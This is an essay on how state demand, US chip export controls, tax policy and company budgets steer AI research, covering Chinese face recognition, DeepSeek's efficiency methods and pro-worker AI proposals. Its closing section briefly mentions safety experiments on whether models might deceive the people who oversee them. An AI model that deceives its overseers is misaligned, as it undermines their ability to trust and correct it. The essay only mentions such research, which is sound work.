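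Software can be registered without being a scientific advance. A "visual recognition system for smart retail" may be a competent application of methods that everyone in the field already knows, and Beraja and colleagues describe most of the products as small inventions. However, the results hold for major releases alone and for video recognition, which is technically harder. Chinese firms also took the top four places in an American government ranking of face-recognition accuracy. The ranking is good evidence of the industry's quality but little evidence of what caused it, and the neural networks that made such accuracy possible existed before most of the contracts.

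The papers follow firms for only two or three years after a contract, so we can't tell whether the firms would return to other work if the police stopped buying. Police purchases helped firms develop products for shops, even when the police only wanted to prevent protests. This didn't require a national plan for commercial software. Japan's Fifth Generation project, by contrast, had a national plan but few customers.

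### Chinese state demand for language models and robots

The Chinese state now promotes AI well beyond face recognition. In 2025, the government's annual work report mentioned large AI models and embodied AI (robots and other machines that act in the physical world) for the first time, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments* (2025). *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, describes the "AI+ Initiative" of August 2025, which set targets for using AI in industry, science and public services. Some provinces have offered to cut cloud companies' electricity bills by up to half, and the state subsidises customers who use AI models. In April 2026, the consultancy Trivium China reported that the government was encouraging state-owned companies to adopt AI agents.

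Surveillance is still part of the demand for AI in China. *The Party's AI* (2025), from the Australian research institute ASPI, draws partly on procurement documents to describe how the authorities use language models to automate censorship and monitor people. Police forces are exploring models from the Chinese company DeepSeek for surveillance, data analysis and report writing, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*. Reuters could not verify all the tenders that Jamestown had seen (Taipei Times, 2025).

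These reports show what officials buy or want to buy, but not that the purchases change what developers research. There are reasons to expect a weaker effect than in face recognition. A language model learns mostly from text, much of it from the public internet, so police video is of little use in training one. DeepSeek also publishes its models' weights, so a police force can install a model without paying DeepSeek or sharing data with it, and the money goes to whichever firm adapts the model.

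Official guidance doesn't direct the demand towards particular developers either. The government's October 2025 guidelines for its own departments suggest uses such as answering enquiries from the public. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated them as *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2026) and notes that they recommend no particular models or providers. Purchases of this kind probably influence how firms adapt finished models more than how developers train new ones.

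Robotics resembles face recognition more closely. Training a robot requires records of physical tasks, which are scarce on the internet but which factories can produce. Luong argues that Chinese factories using AI will generate data to improve it, and that the state has encouraged this by letting companies list data as an asset on their balance sheets. The argument is mostly a forecast. Luong leaves open whether China emphasises open models and rapid deployment by choice or because American export controls limit its access to advanced chips.

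One could test the forecast by comparing similar robotics firms with and without access to data from state-owned factories. The benefit would depend on whether the data reached the developers. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) reported that institutional and technical obstacles still prevented the state from sharing data efficiently with companies outside face recognition.

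### What a democratic government could copy

Protests by Chinese citizens affected AI research by prompting the police to buy better tools for watching them. This was political steering, but close to the opposite of democratic steering, because the people on the street had no say in whether firms could learn from their faces and could not vote out the officials who signed the contracts.

Neither the purchasing nor the reuse of data requires an authoritarian state. Beraja and colleagues compare the purchasing with military support for high technology in Israel and with French nuclear engineering. Data reuse could also work for satellite images or medical records. Beraja and colleagues give the example of Britain's National Health Service (NHS), which signed a contract with Amazon for AI medical services. Amazon would need NHS data to develop the services and could then use what it learned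 in commercial products.

An elected government would need permission for such uses, and some patients would refuse, so it would have less data to offer. In the working paper that preceded the face-recognition study, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2021) concluded that supplying government data may be justified when it greatly benefits other products and people have limited concerns about privacy. A legislature could decide that medical records meet this test and street video does not. It could also give every qualified firm access on the same terms, because data that go only to chosen contractors can discourage new competitors. Equal access would give firms one less reason to bid for public contracts.

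Bargaining power may be harder to copy. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) advises the US Department of Defense on how to become a more attractive customer for AI companies, even though the department has a vast budget. A frontier developer with millions of other customers can turn down a contract whose conditions it dislikes. A public buyer has more influence where it dominates the market or holds data that companies cannot get elsewhere, as a national health service does in medicine.

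## US chip export controls and the design of Chinese models

Police contracts drew Chinese companies into one kind of research by funding it. A government can also restrict something researchers need, as the United States has done since October 2022 by limiting sales of advanced AI chips to China. If Hicks was right that people invent ways to use less of whatever becomes expensive, Chinese developers should have worked harder on ways to use fewer chips. They may instead have done the same research as everyone else, but more slowly.

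### The controls from 2022 to 2026

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the first controls on 7 October 2022. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes their goal as slowing Chinese advances in AI. The controls covered chips that exceeded limits on both computing performance and the speed of the links between chips. Nvidia then designed the H800, a version of its H100 with slower links, for China. A year later BIS dropped the link-speed test, as Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) explains. This extended the controls to the H800. BIS tightened the rules again in December 2024.

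After that, the United States both tightened and loosened its controls. A rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export advanced chips almost anywhere, but BIS announced in May that it would not enforce the rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a powerful but older chip, to approved Chinese customers. The formal policy, which followed in January 2026, limited shipments to half the quantity sold to American customers and came with a 25 per cent tariff, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

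Few H200s reached China at first. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of the controls, testified in July 2026 that exports had been "minimal". Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter ending on 25 October, but in November it said it had stopped shipping them. By then the Chinese government was also limiting imports. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, citing Reuters, reports that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing, which wants to depend less on American technology, had withheld approval for large-scale imports.

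Chinese developers have had fewer good chips than they wanted, but they have always had some, partly because they also found ways round the controls. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Chinese companies could apparently rent time on restricted chips in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore without breaking the law. A rule that BIS issued on 16 November 2026 now requires a licence for chips going to any data centre that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power, equal to about 750 H100s according to a TechCrunch estimate in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Some companies may also have used banned chips. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* cites a study that found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models. The patterns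 suggest that the models were trained on Blackwell chips, a newer Nvidia generation that the United States has never allowed into China.

### How DeepSeek economised

The best-documented response is from DeepSeek, a company that grew out of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer. It trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800 chips. DeepSeek's engineers explain the design in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025). Their network could in theory have connected 16,384 chips, but they write that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept them to just over two thousand.

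One of DeepSeek's methods saves memory. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token it has processed, it stores numbers that its attention mechanism will need to produce the next one. DeepSeek compresses these numbers into a much shorter list and stores only that. V3 needs about 70 kilobytes per token, whereas Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needs 516. For a document of 100,000 tokens, that is 7 gigabytes instead of 52, on a chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Llama needs more partly because it has about twice as many layers, each of which stores its own numbers. Per layer, DeepSeek's model needs about 3.6 times less memory.

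DeepSeek also activates only part of the model for each token, a design called mixture of experts. Most layers of V3 contain 256 small networks, called experts, and the model sends each token to eight of them, plus one more that every token uses. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them, or 5.5 per cent, for each token. Training it takes about 250 billion calculations per token. Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters for every token, takes 2,448 billion, nearly ten times as many.

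V3 also does much of its arithmetic with numbers stored in 8 bits instead of the usual 16, which halves the memory they take up. Rounding errors can spoil training, so DeepSeek kept the most sensitive steps at higher precision. In trials on smaller models, the loss of accuracy stayed below 0.25 per cent.

The last group of methods deals with slow links between chips. The H800's connections to other chips in the same server carry 400 gigabytes a second instead of the H100's 900, a reduction that Zhao and colleagues attribute to "regulatory compliance". During training, DeepSeek therefore avoided splitting single calculations across several chips, which would have required them to exchange data constantly. It also scheduled the work so that chips could calculate while data were in transit, and it reduced traffic between servers, where the links are even slower. If a token's eight experts are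 on eight different servers, its data must cross these slower links eight times. DeepSeek limits each token to experts on at most four servers, and the faster links within each server carry the data to the individual experts.

### Did the controls cause these choices?

The only methods that can be traced directly to an American rule are some of those for slow links. The four-server limit would help on unrestricted H100s too, because the gap in speed between links inside a server and links between servers is even wider on those chips. Zhao and colleagues mainly give cost and memory as reasons for the methods that don't address slow links. Mixture of experts makes slow links more of a problem, because data have to travel between experts on different chips, so DeepSeek is unlikely to have chosen it to suit a chip whose main handicap was its links. A general shortage of chips is a more plausible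 motive, but it is hard to separate from a shortage of money.

Most of the ideas are also older than the controls. Google researchers published a mixture-of-experts language model in 2017 and a way of shrinking the attention store in 2019. Nvidia's software already supported 8-bit training, though DeepSeek says that no large open model had used it before V3. Companies with no trouble buying chips have also adopted mixture of experts to save money, including Mistral in France in 2023 and Meta with Llama 4 in 2025.

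DeepSeek had reasons besides the export controls to economise on computing. In testimony to the science committee of the US House of Representatives, the policy analyst Gregory Allen traced some of DeepSeek's strategies to High-Flyer, whose engineers had already worked intensively on using computers efficiently. Brookings, a Washington research institute, attributes the compute shortage at Chinese laboratories, particularly start-ups, to limited capital as well as to the controls. A start-up with far less money than Google would have looked for savings even if it could buy any chip.

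Another Brookings article argues that the controls led DeepSeek's engineers to focus on training models efficiently by putting unlimited computing power out of reach. This is probably true to some extent, since the controls added scarcity to an existing incentive to be efficient. But we can't determine how much the controls added from DeepSeek's papers, because they don't show what the company would have done if it could buy chips freely.

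Restricting chips can also slow the search for ways to use fewer of them. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out that researchers need computing power to develop and test new algorithms. For example, DeepSeek tried its 8-bit method on models of 16 billion and 230 billion parameters before using it in V3. A laboratory with too few chips for such trials might make little progress on efficiency, even if it is highly motivated.

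### Chinese research before and after the controls

The most relevant study so far is Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues' *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026). They searched the titles and abstracts of AI papers from 2022 to 2025 for terms related to saving resources, such as compression, efficient inference and running models on phones. For each topic, they counted contributions by authors at Chinese and American institutions and measured how much the difference between the two countries had changed since the third quarter of 2022, just before the first controls. China's emphasis on these topics increased relative to that of the US.

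That fits the idea that the controls changed the direction of Chinese research, but it is weak evidence. Jin and colleagues counted papers rather than calculating their share of each country's AI research. They report that Chinese AI publications grew sharply relative to American ones, so the count for almost any topic would probably have risen. Their data also begin only three quarters before the controls, too late to show whether the trend was already under way. ChatGPT was released less than two months after the controls and led researchers everywhere to work on large models, which are expensive to run. A better test would compare the share of Chinese papers on efficiency with the share in other countries that had little money but could buy any chip.

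The same study found that developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, made more copies of projects related to language models around the time of four American policy announcements, three of them export controls. The weekly increase was 0.143 copies per project (about one every seven weeks) for developers classed as Chinese and 0.012 for those classed as American. The researchers inferred nationality from the hour of the day. GitHub records universal time, so their cut-off would count most of a European working day as Chinese. Copying a project is also weak evidence of a change in what researchers try to invent, because it shows interest in using a model.

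*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has a much stronger design. It examines an earlier control, a 2007 American rule that restricted sales to China of goods with both civilian and military uses. Officials had drafted a list of 77 product categories and then removed 18, so the economists could compare Chinese firms that had imported the restricted goods with firms that had imported only the goods taken off the list.

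The firms that lost access increased their research spending by 49.1 per cent relative to the others. Their patent applications rose by 65.1 per cent in technologies related to the restricted goods and by 41.6 per cent in other technologies. With those increases, a firm that had split its patents equally between the two would now have about 54 per cent in the related technologies, so the rule increased research much more than it redirected it. Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods, by contrast, more than quadrupled their applications in the related technologies, while their other patenting did not rise significantly.

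The comparison is good but imperfect. Officials removed goods from the list partly because they mattered less to the military or were available from other countries, and the Chinese government may have been promoting research on goods with greater military use anyway. Most of the restricted goods were also ordinary industrial products, and a patent does not guarantee a competitive substitute.

If the pattern holds for AI, the controls should have redirected Chinese chip makers more than the companies that train models. The trade figures are consistent with this. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026) estimates that controls introduced between 2020 and 2023 reduced American chip exports to China by 21 per cent. Exports of chip-making equipment to China from other countries rose by an average of 66.2 per cent, or about $11 billion a year, which suggests that Chinese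 firms bought more equipment to make their own chips. Model developers have begun to adapt too. *Where Are They Now*, from the newsletter Eye on China, reports that DeepSeek worked with Huawei before launch so that its V4 model would run on Huawei's chips, though sources disagree about which chips trained it. DeepSeek probably would not have done this so soon if it could freely buy Nvidia's best chips.

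### How far behind are Chinese models?

The controls may also have slowed Chinese AI research without changing its direction. Epoch AI (2026) found in May that since January the best open-weight models, the kind DeepSeek publishes, had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. The gap was 8 points on Epoch AI's index of general capability, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the lag at three months. These figures are a reasonable guide to China's position only because many of the strongest open models are Chinese and the leading closed ones are American.

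The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July 2026 that two recent Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier on hacking and other cyber tasks. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag of a newer Chinese model, GLM-5.3, at six to seven months on a different cyber index.

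A lag of a few months doesn't show that the controls failed, because without them there might be no lag. It also doesn't show what Chinese companies could do with only legal chips and their own ideas, because they may have trained on smuggled chips or used distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 is strong for an open model but trails American models by a wide margin at exploiting software flaws. A distilled model can gain many of the original's abilities without matching it on the hardest tasks.

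### Do the controls work or backfire?

People who think the controls work usually point to the quantity of computing power. An Asia Society analysis argues that building a good model is very different from serving it to the world, and that Chinese laboratories are critically short of chips for serving. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that the November 2026 rule on renting chips abroad "sets everyone back in China". RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) rejects the claim that DeepSeek's efficiency shows the controls have backfired. One reason to agree is that DeepSeek published its methods, so an American company with ten times as many chips can use them too and still have ten times the capacity.

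Critics worry more about what the controls encourage. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that laboratories in adversarial countries are working around hardware limits, and that better algorithms increasingly drive progress. Blanding and Wen's *How US Trade Sanctions Fueled China's Innovation Surge* (2026) draws on the 2007 study to warn that restrictions can stimulate the breakthroughs they aim to prevent. American firms also lose customers under the controls. Lawfare cites Federal Reserve researchers who found that chip controls reduced the market value of American companies by more than $150 billion, and adds that a smaller market also leads to less research, which is the market size effect from the energy studies.

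Export controls can hold back China's AI models this year and still strengthen its chip industry ten years later, so supporters and critics can both be right. The political scientist Michael McFaul supports restricting the most sophisticated chips, although he accepts that the policy has prompted Beijing to spend more on making its own. The disagreement is largely about whether a temporary lead in AI justifies creating a more capable competitor in chips. The answer depends on how long Chinese chip makers need to catch up and how much a few months' lead in AI matters in the meantime.

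Any effect the controls had on the direction of research was unintended. European officials who set emission standards wanted carmakers to develop cleaner cars, and could tighten the standards if they did not. American officials wanted Chinese AI to be less capable. They did not set out to make Chinese models cheaper to run or Chinese chips better, and they could not choose which methods DeepSeek would try. Even the clearest effect on design came from a detail of the 2022 rule, a limit on link speed that BIS had dropped more than a year before V3 appeared.

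The H200 sales could have shown whether the new direction would outlast the controls. If Chinese developers had been able to buy the chips freely, some might have gone back to designing mainly for Nvidia's hardware. But Beijing restricted the imports, so they still have a reason to design for Huawei's chips even when Washington lets them buy American ones.

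## Proposals to favour AI that assists workers over AI that replaces them

The export controls changed Chinese research mostly by accident, but some economists want elected governments to redirect AI research on purpose. They want developers to build more tools that make workers better at their jobs and fewer systems that replace workers. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (2026), by the MIT economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson, gives the most detailed programme. Acemoglu developed the theory of directed technical change, and Autor studies how technology affects jobs.

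Acemoglu and colleagues call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills more valuable by expanding what workers can do. Two of the tools they imagine for aircraft maintenance show the difference. One would guide an untrained person through each repair, so the airline would no longer need trained mechanics. The other would analyse a trained mechanic's photographs and notes, suggest tests and fill in the paperwork, so that her training lets her do more. They think only technologies that create new tasks are sure to help workers, as the aeroplane did when it created a need for aircraft mechanics.

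Voters might support a programme to favour AI that assists workers over AI that replaces them. In 2024, 52 per cent of American workers said they were worried about AI's effect on their jobs. Research cited in *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of 33 parliaments, shows that some people whose jobs are at risk want governments to slow or regulate the technology, or to invest in skills, as well as compensation.

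### Why markets may automate too much

Competition should push firms towards the most productive technology, so the economists have to explain why firms would automate too much. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo give part of the answer, arguing that the United States taxes labour too heavily compared with capital. A summary by Sara Brown for MIT's business school puts the average tax rate at 25 per cent on labour and, in the 2000s and 2010s, 5 per cent on capital such as equipment and software.

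Suppose a worker would do a task for $80 and a machine could do it for $90. If taxes add 25 per cent to the cost of the worker and 5 per cent to the cost of the machine, the firm pays $100 for the worker or $94.50 for the machine, so it automates the task even though the worker was cheaper before tax. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo estimate that the best mix of taxes would raise employment by 4.02 per cent and labour's share of national income by 0.78 percentage points. They would also tax automation itself if Congress would pass only smaller reforms, because automating tasks that are only just worth automating raises productivity little but still displaces people.

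Firms also ignore part of the cost of lost jobs. If a worker earns $100 at a firm and could earn only $70 elsewhere, replacing the worker with a $95 machine saves the firm $5 and costs the worker $30. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms aim automation at tasks where workers earn more than they could elsewhere. Managers may choose a technology that lowers total output if shareholders gain from it.

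AI developers respond to what those managers buy. They have built up expertise in selling automation software, and start-ups often want to sell to the big developers or be bought by them. Acemoglu and colleagues also blame the ambitions of AI researchers, many of whom regard artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as machines that exceed all human capabilities, as the field's highest goal. Acemoglu and colleagues say that, as economists, they have little idea how to change those ambitions.

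The tax argument is the best documented of these. Acemoglu and colleagues concede that there are no authoritative estimates of how AI investment divides between replacing and assisting workers, so they rely partly on anecdotes. One of their examples of pro-worker AI came from an ordinary company, a Chinese delivery platform that in 2024 added a voice chatbot for couriers with impaired hearing, who had struggled to phone customers. The gap between their customer reviews and those of other couriers disappeared. Companies already build some tools of this kind, but nobody has measured how many more they should build.

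### When steering is better than redistribution

If a government could move money from the owners of capital to workers at no cost, it would have no reason to steer technology to raise workers' incomes, because it could let firms maximise output and then share the proceeds. *Steering Technological Progress* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2021) starts from this case and then rules out such transfers. The planner in its model can influence incomes only by choosing technologies, which determine wages and the return on capital.

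In their automation example, machines do a share A of all tasks and people do the rest. Output is

Y = (K/A)^A × (L/(1−A))^(1−A)

where K is the amount of capital and L the amount of labour. Owners of capital receive the share A of output, and workers receive 1−A. Suppose, for illustration, that K is 60 and L is 40. Output is highest, at 100, when firms automate 60 per cent of tasks, which is what an unregulated market would do. Workers then receive 40.

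Now suppose that one person in five lives off capital, that the planner counts everyone equally, and that an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich. The planner would then automate only about 40 per cent of tasks. Output would fall to about 92, but workers would receive about 55. The owners would lose 23 for the workers to gain 15, so a third of what the owners gave up would be wasted. Taxes and benefits would be a better way to move that much income if they wasted less. Small amounts of steering are much less wasteful. Reducing automation from 60 to 55 per cent lowers output by half a per cent and wastes only about a tenth of what the owners lose. On these numbers, a little steering makes sense unless the tax and benefit system is very efficient, but a lot makes sense only if that system is inefficient.

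The later version, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026), adds that steering may be worthwhile only for a time. As technology reduces the value of labour, steering becomes more useful at first, but past a threshold it becomes less useful and governments should rely more on redistribution. That is plausible, because if wages make up only 5 per cent of national income, even doubling them would give workers another 5 per cent of it. Korinek and Stiglitz think that past that threshold, steering should aim more at human well-being than at the productivity of labour.

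Their model also shows that a tool can assist workers and still reduce their pay. The wage relative to the return on capital is

wL/wK = (aL/aK)^ρ

where aL and aK measure how productive technology makes labour and capital. The exponent ρ is negative when firms need both and can't easily replace one with the other. If ρ is −1, doubling what each worker can do halves the wage relative to the return on capital. In an economy that starts with equal amounts of both, the wage itself falls by about 11 per cent. Firms can get the work they need from fewer people, and demand doesn't grow enough to make up for it. Korinek and Stiglitz suspect that this happened to drivers when ride-sharing apps made them more efficient. Whether an AI assistant is good for the people who use it therefore depends on how much more of their work customers want when it gets cheaper.

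### How the proposals would reach a laboratory

Acemoglu and colleagues propose taxing the hiring and training of workers at the same marginal rate as investment in equipment and software. Employers would then have less reason to replace workers, and developers would have a smaller market for AI that does so. Officials would not have to judge individual AI systems. But developers whose investors are betting on AGI may care little about what employers currently want to buy.

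Public research could influence developers by giving them methods to copy. Acemoglu and colleagues propose public funding for studies of how people and AI work together, because some combinations do worse than the person or the AI alone. They also suggest prizes like those DARPA offered for driverless vehicles. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) proposes benchmarks that measure how well a person and an AI system perform together. Most economic models leave out leaderboards and publication norms, although these affect what researchers work on every day. The speech-recognition tests of the 1980s are a reason to think benchmarks could steer research. A benchmark also costs little, and a laboratory can respond to it without waiting for the tax code to change.

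Purchasing could have a larger effect in health care and education, where the public already pays much of the bill. American government insurance programmes paid $2.1 trillion for health care in 2023, 43 per cent of the national total, and public money covers 92 per cent of spending on schools. Governments could use this money to buy tools designed to support nurses and teachers, or to pay clinics for treatment by nurse practitioners who use AI. In *From Firms to Computation*, Harré (2025) proposes scoring bids for public contracts partly by how well a system complements people.

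Government purchasing power of this kind has created a market for software before, but without making the software good for the people who had to use it. After a 2009 law offered American hospitals money for adopting electronic records and penalised those that did not, the proportion using them rose from about 10 per cent to nearly all in less than a decade. However, many doctors complain that they now spend too much time typing.

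Licensing rules would also have to change, because a tool that helps nurse practitioners diagnose patients has few buyers where only doctors may make diagnoses. The American Medical Association has resisted wider powers for nurse practitioners for decades, so one group of workers may oppose a reform that helps another.

Unions and works councils, which represent employees inside a company, could influence which systems employers buy. Korinek and Stiglitz think both groups are well placed to judge how an innovation would affect their members. Since 2021, German works councils have had a legal right to consult an expert at the employer's expense when they assess AI. This gives workers some say over deployment, but a developer would notice only if many large employers asked for the same thing.

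Acemoglu and colleagues also propose stricter antitrust enforcement, which could leave room for start-ups with other business models, and new rights for people whose work developers use as training data. Such rights would make it more expensive to train a system on the expertise of the people it might replace.

### Do labour shortages change what people invent?

All the tax proposals assume that the cost of labour affects invention, and studies of machinery support this. In *Induced Automation* (2021), Dechezleprêtre, Hémous and colleagues used words in patents to identify machines that automate work. They then compared firms that sold machines in different countries, using each firm's past patents to infer where it sold them. The study of fuel prices and car patents, which Dechezleprêtre also co-wrote, made a similar comparison.

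In one study, a 10 per cent rise in low-skilled wages led firms to file roughly 20 to 60 per cent more automation patents. Higher wages for skilled workers tended to reduce automation research, perhaps because skilled people operate the machines. After German labour reforms in the early 2000s held down pay for the lowest earners, foreign firms more exposed to Germany reduced their automation inventions relative to other firms.

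*Labor supply and automation innovation* (Danzer, Feuerbaum and Gaessler, 2024) studied how an increase in the number of workers affected automation inventions in Germany. In the 1990s and 2000s, German authorities assigned immigrants of German descent to particular regions, so they could not choose places where business was good. One additional worker for every 1,000 manual and unskilled workers reduced a region's automation inventions by 0.05 patents. The effect was strongest after two years and appeared only in industries with many low-skilled workers.

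Ageing has a similar effect because factories depend heavily on middle-aged workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo, in *Demographics and Automation* (2022), found that ageing alone accounts for about 35 per cent of the differences between countries in robot adoption. Countries that aged faster also produced more automation inventions. This is weaker evidence of cause than the evidence from the German placement policy, because countries such as Japan and South Korea differ from others in many ways besides ageing.

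Labour shortages can also spread inventions that already exist. In 1964 the United States ended a programme that had admitted nearly half a million Mexican farm workers for seasonal jobs. Within about five years, machines were harvesting nearly all of California's canning tomatoes. Researchers at the University of California had already developed the harvester through public research that began in the late 1940s, and the shortage created demand for it.

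If AI research responded to labour costs as strongly as machinery research does, a tax cut that made low-skilled labour 10 per cent cheaper would reduce automation inventions by roughly 20 to 40 per cent. That assumption is very uncertain, because the patents studied mostly cover machines for manual work, while language models do office work. The studies also suggest that higher wages, which most unions want, encourage firms to automate. A payroll tax cut avoids this problem by making workers cheaper to employ without reducing their pay.

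Dechezleprêtre and colleagues found no similar response to labour costs in other machinery patents. Their study is therefore evidence that labour costs change how much automation research firms do, but not that firms doing less of it develop tools for workers instead. The programme needs both effects, so taxes alone probably wouldn't be enough.

### Taxes that redistribute and taxes that steer

Many recent proposals to tax AI would not change the direction of research. A tax steers invention only if developers can owe less tax, or sell more, by building something different. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill for a one-time tax on large AI companies, payable in stock, would give the public a share of their value regardless of what they had built. A cut in payroll taxes could change what developers build, even if the law did not mention AI.

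Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, look for ways to redistribute income "without limiting technology adoption". They would tax workers whose skills AI companies need, such as machine-learning engineers, and pay people whose wages AI pushes down. The tax rate needed only to keep those people at their old standard of living first rises and then falls as AI becomes more productive, while the rate needed to share the gains equally keeps rising. They treat the productivity of AI as given and assume that people work the same amount whatever the tax, so their model can't show whether taxing engineers would slow research.

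Other taxes could change how much firms use AI without changing its design. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, find that a government should at first subsidise AI and then start to tax it when office workers consider switching to manual jobs. Their model includes only one kind of AI, so developers in it cannot switch to another kind.

Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, list three purposes for an AI tax: to discourage harm, to redistribute gains and costs, and to pay for oversight. They report that Virginia's legislators approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. Such a tax may encourage developers to find more efficient ways of training models. That would change the direction of research, but cheaper training helps developers build agents that replace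 workers as much as it helps them build tools that assist workers.

As of late 2026, no government appears to have adopted a tax or purchasing rule that favours AI that assists workers over AI that replaces them. The closest precedent is South Korea's "robot tax", announced in 2017, which was actually a cut in the tax credit for investment in industrial automation. Faivre and Cen cite a study suggesting that the cut could be a cost-effective way to create jobs. But it applied to factory equipment, and South Korea still has more robots per factory worker than any other country.

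*Does the U.S. Tax Code Favor Automation?*, a Brookings paper by Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, argues for reducing bonus depreciation, which lets firms deduct much of the cost of new equipment immediately. Congress moved in the opposite direction in July 2025, when it made a full immediate deduction permanent.

Some critics think light taxes on machinery are good for workers. ITIF, a technology think tank in Washington, argued in 2020 that higher taxes on machinery would significantly lower wage growth. Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers* objects that the case against self-checkout machines leaves out the other work cashiers can do once they no longer have to run the till. Economists have long argued for taxing capital lightly because investment falls sharply when taxes rise. Acemoglu and his co-authors reply that labour and capital are about equally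 sensitive to tax, according to BloombergQuint's *To Protect Good Jobs, End Tax Breaks for Job-Killing Technology*. Even if they are right, a tax on all equipment would also fall on tools that assist workers, which is a good reason to begin by cutting the tax on labour.

### Can anyone tell an assistant from a replacement?

In *WTF is pro-worker AI?*, a response to Acemoglu and colleagues, the economist Joshua Gans complains that he does not know what pro-worker AI is and doubts that anyone does. Their own examples partly support him. One is an AI assistant that guides cleaners with disabilities through their tasks and checks the results, which they call potentially pro-worker. Another is the app that Amazon uses to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers, which they say is not pro-worker. They guess that the two use much the same technology and write that the difference is "intention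 rather than technology". They are also unsure whether a search tool for American patent examiners is pro-worker. If it lets examiners make deeper comparisons, it makes their expertise more valuable, but if it only speeds up their existing work, the patent office may need fewer of them.

This is a serious problem for any rule that requires an official to classify a system before anyone uses it. In Korinek and Stiglitz's formula, the tax on a technology depends on how it changes each group's income and how much each group needs the money. Nobody could calculate that for a new language model, and they offer the formula as a guide rather than a practical tax schedule. Equal taxes on labour and capital avoid the problem, and purchasing reduces it because a hospital can try a tool and see whether its nurses take on more difficult work.

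The problem is worse for general models, which can both assist people and replace them. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that pro-worker AI is a different vision for using technology, not a fundamentally different technology. Most of their measures would therefore influence products built on a model more than the model itself. Developers still face research choices, such as how much to train a model to work alone for hours and how much to train it to explain its reasoning to a colleague and notice when to ask her a question. One model can have both skills, but researchers and compute used for one are not available for the other.

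Barnett and colleagues, the founders of Mechanize, think the choice between assisting and replacing workers is temporary. They compare giving a cleaner a better vacuum cleaner with building a robot that cleans the room alone. Even the best vacuum cleaner needs somebody in the room, but a manufacturer could build a thousand robots for a thousand rooms. Acemoglu and colleagues answer that automation has to be almost flawless to be useful, while an adviser can make mistakes and still help an expert. This is a good argument about unreliable systems, but it weakens as they become more reliable. Acemoglu and colleagues also think AGI is a distant goal. If they are wrong, Korinek and Stiglitz's threshold will come sooner, and redistribution will matter more than steering. Even then, a few years of better tools could be worth having, provided a government did not neglect the benefit system in the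 meantime.

Faivre and Cen warn that AI companies could also respond to a tax on electricity or water by shopping for the lowest rates, including by moving computation abroad. Moving computation would do less to weaken a payroll tax cut, because the cut applies where the work takes place. A hospital in Ohio can't move its patients abroad to get a different tax on nurses, wherever its software runs. But AI developers sell worldwide, so a tax change in a small country would have little effect on what they build. A change in the United States or the European Union would have some effect because those markets are large.

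## Safety research inside AI companies

Taxes and purchasing rules influence developers through their customers, but customers have little reason to pay for much safety research. A hospital that buys a tool to help its nurses, for example, is unlikely to pay extra for experiments on whether next year's models might deceive the people who oversee them. The leaders of a few companies therefore decide, mostly by themselves, how much of this research to fund.

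### How companies divide compute and staff

A frontier developer divides its compute among capability research, safety research and serving customers. In September 2026 Anthropic described part of its split in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Safety work used about 6 per cent of the company's research and development compute between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The figure excludes compute used to serve customers and depends on what Anthropic counts as safety work. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta do not appear to have published a comparable figure.

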